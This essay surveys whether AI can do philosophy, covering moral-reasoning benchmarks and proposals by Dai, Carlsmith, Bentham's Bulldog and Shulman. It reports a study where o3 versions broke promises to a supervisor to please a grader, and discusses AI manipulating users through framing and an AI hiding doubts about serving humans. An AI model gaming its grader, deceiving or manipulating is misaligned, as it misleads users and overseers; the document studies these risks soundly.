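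The first AI Philosophy Competition should provide better evidence about full-length work. Entrants had until 31 October 2026 to submit essays written mainly by AI, and a panel including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge them, according to the *AI Philosophy Competition* announcement. The results are due at the end of January. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) called the judges good but noted that they lean towards technical areas, where language models might do better. The prizes total $11,000, which suggests that there is little money in automating philosophy.

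### The dispute over moral reasoning

For *MoReBench* (2025), the largest test of moral reasoning, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion is something a good answer should include or avoid, and an AI judge decides whether the model's reasoning meets it. Models met about 80% of the criteria on avoiding harm but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations against each other, which at first seemed to show a clear failure.

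Their moral scores also had almost no relation to their scores on mathematics, programming and general tests, with correlations between −0.245 and 0.216. Chiu and colleagues concluded that gains in technical reasoning had not fully carried over to moral situations.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, blamed much of the poor result on the test. They asked models to write the criteria, as the experts had done. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the experts' criteria. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After they had AI models rewrite those criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

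Their reply does more to discredit the low scores than to show that AI reasons well. GPT-5.4, one of the models they were scoring, proposed the rewritten criteria, and looser criteria are easier to meet. Under the new criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. A test on which those two models nearly tie probably measures whether an answer mentions the right considerations, which is only the start of moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the method can't check whether a recommendation follows coherently from the analysis.

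Mentioning the right considerations may also be easier in a test than in life. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional philosophers and untrained people. The models generally did better than the untrained people on standard short cases. But the researchers warned that such cases leave out irrelevant details, and so may substantially overstate the models' ability.

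Newer models do well at recognising philosophical views in people's writing. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), leading models identified the legal philosophies expressed in judges' opinions. The models agreed with law-trained readers almost as often as those readers agreed with each other.

### Why philosophical ability is hard to measure

A low score may reflect flaws in the test more than the AI's ability, even when answers are checkable. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, researchers corrected grading errors and faulty questions in physics benchmarks, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score on one of them rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Physicists could find those errors because the questions had right answers. Zhu and Lazar had no right answers to check against when they rewrote the moral criteria, so they couldn't settle whether the new versions were better or merely easier.

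A missing score is even weaker evidence of slow progress. Philosophers have no proof checker, so if an AI produced an excellent argument about personal identity, they might disagree about it for decades, as they do about human work. They may also stop calling a question philosophical once there is a reliable way to answer it, as happened with parts of logic. An AI that supplied the method might therefore be credited with progress in mathematics or computer science instead of philosophy.

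High scores are also hard to interpret, because agreement with experts does not establish truth. Cooper and colleagues reduced this problem by rating arguments rather than conclusions. In one exercise, raters spent seven to eight hours discussing 52 critiques, and only three large disagreements remained. This shows that careful people can agree on the quality of an argument, but people with similar training can also make the same mistake, and they would then mark down a model that avoided it.

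A model might also earn good marks by imitation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Julia Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates the outward form of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments. Philosophers who rate single, polished answers could easily miss this.

Mathematicians can catch a false step in a polished argument more quickly than philosophers can, because a proof checker will reject the proof. A comparable flaw in an essay on ethics might go uncorrected for years.

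### Is there a gap, and did alignment methods cause it?

There is almost certainly a gap at the level of research. AI has helped resolve longstanding conjectures in mathematics, and none of the philosophical tests shows anything close to that. In those tests, AI wrote good short answers, listed relevant considerations and judged arguments somewhat less well than experts.

It is much less clear that AI is improving more slowly at philosophy in general. In both studies that compared older and newer models, philosophical performance rose fast. The comparison with mathematics is also unfair because the most careful test of philosophical judgement included no models later than August 2025, while the work on longstanding conjectures dates from 2026. Someone would have to repeat that test with models from late 2026 to find out whether the gap is growing.

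None of this shows that alignment methods are to blame. Testing Dai's claim would require comparing models trained by debate or amplification with otherwise similar models trained without them, and no study here did that. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary alignment training. Cooper and colleagues worried that training models to please users might spoil their judgement, and that safety training might make them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. They found that newer and generally more capable models usually judged arguments better, so any such damage was too small to outweigh other improvements. The damage could still have slowed progress in philosophy relative to mathematics, but training with verifiable rewards would explain a lag without it.

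## How could AI be made better at philosophy?

No program can check whether a philosophical argument is sound, so developers need another standard of good reasoning. That standard might come from a theory of how philosophy works, from the example of human philosophers, from AI graders, or from success on other questions whose answers people can check. Some researchers would rather leave philosophy to humans and use AI only as an assistant.

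### Understand it, copy it or protect it

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai compared human philosophy to a machine that nobody understands but that is people's only way of solving some very important problems. Ideally, people would take the machine apart, learn how it works and build more. Failing that, they could train an AI to imitate it, or put layers of protection around the original.

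Solving metaphilosophy would let people understand philosophical reasoning itself and not only its results, which Dai calls a white-box solution. Programmers could then build good philosophical reasoning into an AI, or use the theory to score an AI's arguments. Dai sees a precedent in how people once applied philosophy directly to questions about nature, then used it to work out the scientific method, which answers such questions much faster. He sees similar precedents in logic for mathematics and decision theory for choices. Decision theory is a weaker precedent, because experts still disagree about its foundations.

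This plan assumes there is a right way to do philosophy. A commenter under Dai's 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought there might be none, just as there are no "right" preferences. Dai had considered this possibility himself and wished more people would study it. The plan could also take too long. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, his page of brief posts, he estimated that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, based on the progress of fields such as metaethics.

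AI could start imitating philosophers sooner, because they have left plenty of writing to learn from. But that writing leaves out the hidden changes in their thinking, and people who don't understand how philosophers think can't tell whether the AI will keep reaching the same conclusions as they would.

One commenter suggested building a series of increasingly good models of philosophy, then comparing them with each other and with human reasoning they had not seen. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on their advice. The commenter would count the models as agreeing even if their answers differed, as long as the other models considered each answer acceptable and not disastrous.

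Dai replied that the models could fail unnoticed on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody had yet recognised. For example, a team testing such models in 1800 would hardly have asked whether it is wrong to delete a copy of a mind. Checking whether the models agree would not reveal the gap either, since models that learn from the same books are likely to share it. Dai considered this approach much riskier than solving metaphilosophy or protecting human reflection.

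To protect reflection, he imagined putting some of the best philosophers and AI researchers in a safe environment, with good rules for interacting and no time pressure. They could delegate work to other reasoning processes but would not have to. The people could be simulations, as in his 2018 proposal for an AI that answers to idealized humans. The long reflection would also free everyone from time pressure.

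Protection has the advantage that nobody needs to understand philosophy first. But it assumes that people would reach good answers given enough time and safety. We can't confirm this from history, and a closed group could talk itself into a shared mistake. The commenter doubted that anyone could specify a reasoning process that deserves complete confidence. Dai admitted that he had not worked out the details but didn't think this would be hugely difficult.

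### What Carlsmith thinks AI needs

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith treats philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people who agree about how to treat each other may be unsure whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. To decide, they compare their intuitions about particular cases with general principles and revise both until the two fit together. AI systems will have to extend concepts such as honesty to situations no human has faced. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity.

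Carlsmith suspects that some of these questions, especially in ethics, have no objectively correct answer. People may still care how an AI extends their concepts, so he wants AI to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. This might be harder to teach than science, because there may be no independent truth to lead an AI to the methods humans use.

He divides the task into capability and disposition. He expects AI to gain the capability by default, though perhaps later than people need it, because a superintelligent AI would know how humans would extend their ethics to a new case. He worries more about disposition, because an AI that knows how humans would reason may still reason differently.

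Carlsmith argues that people don't need to settle questions about consciousness, metaethics or decision theory now, or even know how to settle them. He thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions, doesn't go rogue, and helps civilisation take its next few steps well. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that killing everyone is forbidden. People also survive many philosophical mistakes, and an AI can often ask when it is unsure.

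His main exception is manipulation. People disagree about which kinds of influence are manipulative, and an AI that can predict how a person will respond to every possible sentence will face this question constantly. Asking the person may not help, for any of three reasons:

- The situation may be too complicated for a human to understand.
- There may be no time to ask.
- The way the AI explains the situation may determine the answer.

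Suppose an AI knows that a patient will choose surgery if it describes the survival rate first, and refuse if it describes the complications first. It can ask which order the patient prefers, but the wording of that question may also influence the reply. People cannot postpone the question of what counts as manipulation until AI can help them answer it, because the AI helping them could manipulate them. This is the strongest reason to work on AI's philosophical ability early, even for someone who accepts the rest of Carlsmith's argument.

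Carlsmith suggests training AI on examples of people extending a concept while making a real decision. He prefers these to the broad theoretical arguments in most academic papers. He would also have leading experts grade AI's reasoning, with AI helping them judge work beyond their own level, and would study how AI systems change their views when they reflect in a contained setting. Tools for inspecting a model's internals could show whether it reasons in ways people trust.

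Dai replied that expert examples and grades are slow and expensive to collect, and that human evaluations are unsafe targets for an AI with superhuman powers of optimisation. He added that philosophers disagree so much that many human ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose one tradition on everybody or reproduce every tradition, and he found neither acceptable. Carlsmith argues persuasively that people don't need every answer in advance, but his methods still depend heavily on human judgement, and he acknowledges that philosophy never provides empirical feedback that could correct that judgement.

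### A ladder of graders

In his guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog described a way to go beyond human judgement. Human philosophers grade AI systems, and developers modify the systems to earn better grades. The resulting AI then grades the next generation, which grades the one after that.

The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many students can see that Derek Parfit's work on personal identity is excellent, though they couldn't have written it. If each generation of AI can also judge work slightly above its own level, successive generations could become far better at philosophy than humans. Developers could run several such series of AIs and trust the conclusions on which they converge.

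Graders would reward the quality of the reasoning, not agreement with their views. But Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a sufficiently wrong conclusion is evidence of bad reasoning, so the graders' opinions could still affect the grades. Philosophers in a slave-owning society, for example, might have marked down an argument for abolishing slavery because they found the conclusion absurd. He also recognises that the best possible Kantian may be no better or worse at philosophy than the best possible utilitarian, in which case the ladders would never converge.

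Even with excellent graders, the AI might learn to please them instead of learning philosophy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this kind of behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

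| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured completion | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Its average preference for the grader over users and developers across 14 coding tests also rose during training, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

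This is a serious problem for the ladder. An AI that optimizes for its grader's approval and an AI that optimizes for good reasoning behave identically as long as the grader rewards good reasoning. Grades can't be used to distinguish them until the questions exceed the grader's ability, and the ladder is supposed to lead to those questions. An AI that has learned to seek approval would then become the next grader. Seeking approval does less damage in formal mathematics, because the way to get a proof checker to accept an answer is usually to prove the theorem.

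The experiment does not show that the ladder would fail, because it tested coding and honesty rather than philosophy, and the versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a company would give a released model. Its method could even help. Developers could teach one copy of an AI philosopher that its graders admire Kant and another that they admire Mill, then give both the same dilemma. If the copies reached opposite conclusions, the developers would know that the AI was following its graders.

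If the ladders all began with the same philosophers, convergence between them would be weaker evidence than it seems, because every AI might have learned the same tastes. In a Forethought interview with Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, Fin Moorhouse doubted that AI systems can evaluate each other as well as the plan requires. They also discussed whether humans could tell that an AI was better at philosophy than any person.

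### Choose the methods on questions with answers

Under Carl Shulman's plan, developers would train several superintelligent AI systems to reason in different ways. One might give intuitions heavy weight, another might favour simple theories over ones that fit the data more closely, and a third might trust general principles over judgements about particular cases. Developers would test the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the most successful ones about philosophy, so nobody would need to grade philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan.

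Some good reasoning habits would probably carry over from forecasting to philosophy. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. A forecaster who makes this mistake will lose points on questions about the size of a disaster, so a way of reasoning that corrects it should score better. The same correction seems right when someone compares harm to a thousand people with harm to a million.

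Simplicity is a harder case. Experiments have often vindicated simple theories, so scientists have reason to prefer them, but no experiment has shown that the truth about ethics is simple. Suppose one AI trusts a simple principle over a strong intuition and another does the opposite. In physics, measurements can correct both AIs, so they might score equally well. They could still disagree about whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five, and their physics scores would be no reason to believe either.

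Bentham's Bulldog recognises that an AI may need the right intuitions as well as the right methods, and that success in science might not provide them. He suggests combining the views of several successful systems so that no single system's peculiarities determine the future, but this doesn't help if the systems all share an error.

There is little evidence on whether good methods carry over from checkable problems to philosophy, and what exists is somewhat discouraging. Cooper and colleagues found that extended thinking, which they believe developers train mainly on checkable problems, made little difference to how well models judged conceptual arguments. But their result concerns today's training, whereas Shulman's plan would compare whole approaches to reasoning in much more capable systems.

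Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that the world could, in principle, build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. He points out that people seem to know things they cannot check, such as that stars continue to exist after they move beyond the visible universe. If humans can have such knowledge, AI may be able to have it too, but neither plan gives people a good way to confirm that an AI does.

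### Leave the philosophy to people

Other researchers would use AI to help people reason about philosophy, but leave the conclusions to them. They expect aligned AI to be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views of its own to act on. It could trace the consequences of a theory, find contradictions and collect neglected objections. Much of this work is close to logic, where AI is already strong. Users could reject advice they found unconvincing.

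This is probably the most practical option for now, and it fits Carlsmith's view that people need to take only the next few steps well. But users need an interest in philosophy, the time to pursue it, and the ability to recognise a good argument when an assistant presents one.

Dai's worry about AI corrupting people's values applies even to aligned assistants. A user might ask for the best case for a view they already hold, and an assistant that complied would leave them more certain without improving their understanding. Other people could also use their assistants to persuade that user deliberately.

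Carlsmith's point about manipulation makes this worse, because an assistant can't present a thousand arguments at once. It has to choose which to give first and how to word them, and those choices may decide what the user believes. Even an assistant with no philosophical views needs some standard for choosing fairly. Dai suspects that people may have to solve metaphilosophy to defend themselves against AI persuasion. If so, they couldn't avoid the problem by relying on assistants.

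Assistants can still be useful. A user could consult several that argue for different positions, or ask one to find faults in the user's own view. These precautions should reduce the danger, but nobody knows whether they would be enough against an assistant far more persuasive than any human.

### Alignment training may get in the way

Dai has also argued that training an AI to be aligned can make it worse at philosophy. Philosophers have not settled what values are, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about it. On some views, there are objective moral truths, which might require an AI to act against its users' wishes. On others, an AI's real values are whatever it would endorse after reflection, and these might differ from any human's. An AI that takes such views seriously cannot be certain that it should serve humans.

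Alignment training may discourage this doubt. Dai thinks an AI might come to firmly deny that moral truths exist, because denying them makes obedience easier to justify. It might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never doubt its own values. Or it might keep its doubts but hide them, which would be deceptive. He sees a similar conflict with corrigibility, since an AI that understood philosophy better than its users would often have to accept corrections it had good reason to think wrong.

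Training an AI to accept correction could itself make it worse at philosophy, apart from any effect of checkable rewards. But accepting correction doesn't have to conflict with good philosophy. People often keep promises without knowing what makes promises binding, and an AI could accept correction in the same way while uncertain about metaethics. Its uncertainty might even give it a reason to, because its own values could be wrong in ways it can't detect. The danger is that training rewards only obedience and the AI justifies it with bad arguments.

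A commenter proposed dividing the work among separate AI systems. One would do philosophical research without thinking of itself as an agent, another would plan on behalf of people, and others would simply follow instructions. The research system could then question human authority without the power to act on its conclusions. This looks promising, but the planner would still have to use the research and could then face the same conflict.

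### Few people and little money

When Dai published *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* in September 2023, he could find almost nobody else working on the subject. He had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and nobody had mentioned it. He described four people he knew, without naming them:

- One expected the first group to build advanced AI to gain a big lead, create digital copies of human minds and let them handle the philosophy.
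- Another was fairly sure of having a solution but was too busy to publish it.
- A third kept the problem in mind while working mostly on other things.
- The last thought it important and neglected, but felt better suited to making AI follow its users' intentions.

Dai considered funding a prize or grants himself but was reluctant, partly because he did not want to promote ideas with his own money.

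The commenter who doubted that metaphilosophy has a right answer also thought it less urgent than regulation and preventing extinction. The commenter was building a company and expected to learn more from that than from abstract thought, reasoning that people think badly without regular feedback from the world. Dai asked which philosophical questions building a company would clarify. He also said that extinction is not the worst possible outcome, and that he was somewhat more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by AI aligned only in a narrow technical sense.

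The subject has gained some attention since then. In 2024 an essay competition offered prizes for work on automating wisdom and philosophy. In early 2026 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob, Oly Sourbut and Rose Hadshar published designs for AI tools that could improve people's judgement. In an April episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar discussed tools for tracking how reliable sources are and for helping people negotiate. Such tools may help people think more clearly, but they do not provide a standard for good philosophy.

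AI companies employ some people who work on these questions, including Carlsmith, but Dai thinks the field needs many more philosophers. He would not necessarily have them try to solve the hardest problems right away. They could first explain those problems to AI researchers, many of whom do not recognise them.

In a 2026 Forethought interview, Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future. They also discussed whether a good future requires philosophers to agree, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Dai has written elsewhere that his main hopes were a lasting pause in AI development and AI that is both aligned and philosophically competent. He says he has become less hopeful about such AI because alignment and philosophical competence conflict.

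In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he also warned that people in a larger field may become overconfident in a proposed solution if their careers and status depend on it. He therefore wants any movement to admit early that it may not solve these problems in time without a long pause.
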